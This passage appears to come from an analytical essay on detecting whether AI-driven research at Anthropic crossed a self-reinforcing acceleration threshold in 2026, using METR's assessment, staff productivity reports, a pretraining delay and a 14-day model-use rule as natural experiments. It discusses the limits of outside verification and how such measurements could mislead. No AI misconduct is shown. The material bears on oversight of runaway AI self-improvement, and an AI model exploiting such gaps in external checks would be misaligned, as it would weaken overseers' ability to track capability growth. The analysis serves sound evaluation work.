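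Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The index also favours tasks that are easy to verify, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's own team disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

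*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the twofold threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

We couldn't infer the loop strength even from an exact doubling, because the same speed-up could come from a loop well below the threshold or from one above it. AI's 80% share of the speed-up would by itself have made growth about 1.7 times as fast. If we treat the index as a measure of algorithmic efficiency and use the growth equation with an = 0.4, a rise in k from 0.2 to 0.53 would eventually have this effect. But growth takes time to adjust, so if k jumped in October 2025 and growth was still adjusting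 a year later, k would have to be about 1.2.

Staff reports are inconclusive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that employees using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the method of Cunningham and colleagues, this doubling amounts to more than 15% per point only if the two models are less than 4.5 points apart. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

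### Timing the effect of a known shock

A better test would time the recovery from a known disturbance, as in the yeast experiment. AI companies sometimes cause such disturbances by delaying their own research. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

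The effect of such a delay would be hard to measure. At 15 index points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points. If the correlation time is 2.5 years, about 1.2 points of the shortfall would remain a year later. If errors were as large as those Epoch gives for o3, an evaluator would need about 23 independent scores at each date to tell the two values apart. The evaluator would also have to know how capable Anthropic's models would have been without the delay.

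An evaluator would also need similar shocks at different times to show that recovery was slowing. In the growth equation without a delay, the return time depends on outside inputs and not on loop strength, so an evaluator might miss an approaching threshold even with data from a series of pauses.

A lasting gain in compute could reveal more, because its eventual effect grows as k approaches 1. With a = 0.36 and b = 1, a lasting 20% rise in the outside part of research effort above its previous path would eventually put algorithmic efficiency 14% above its own previous path if k is 0.5, and 93% above it if k is 0.9. Only about a third of the gain, measured in logarithms, would appear in the first year.

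Anthropic has also created a shock that will repeat. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, so its researchers suddenly get a better assistant when the 14 days end. The change in their output would help measure how research effort responds to capability, a number Cunningham and colleagues could not find. If the new model scored 3 points more than the old one, output should rise by about 52% at Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point, but by only about 30% at 9% per point.

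New models appear too rarely for this test, so it would need a more frequent measure of research output, such as the weekly reduction in the compute needed to train a small model to a fixed score. Anthropic could give randomly chosen teams access on day 15 and use the teams still waiting as a control. An outside evaluator would have to record the dates because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic can see its original schedule or the day pretraining starts.

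The results could still mislead. Researchers can keep finding improvements during a pause in training and use them all in the next run, so capability would seem to recover quickly even if research had not sped up. Under the 14-day rule, staff might save suitable tasks for day 15, which would exaggerate the new model's usefulness. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies, so researchers may have learned to use the model before the 14 days are over. Companies also choose when to pause, probably when a new model worries them most, so the pace of research may be changing for other reasons at the same time.

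A company can also catch up by learning from its rivals, as in Burtsev's network model, so Anthropic could recover quickly from its own pause even if the industry as a whole were above the threshold. A pause by every leading laboratory would test the shared loop but leave no laboratory as a control.
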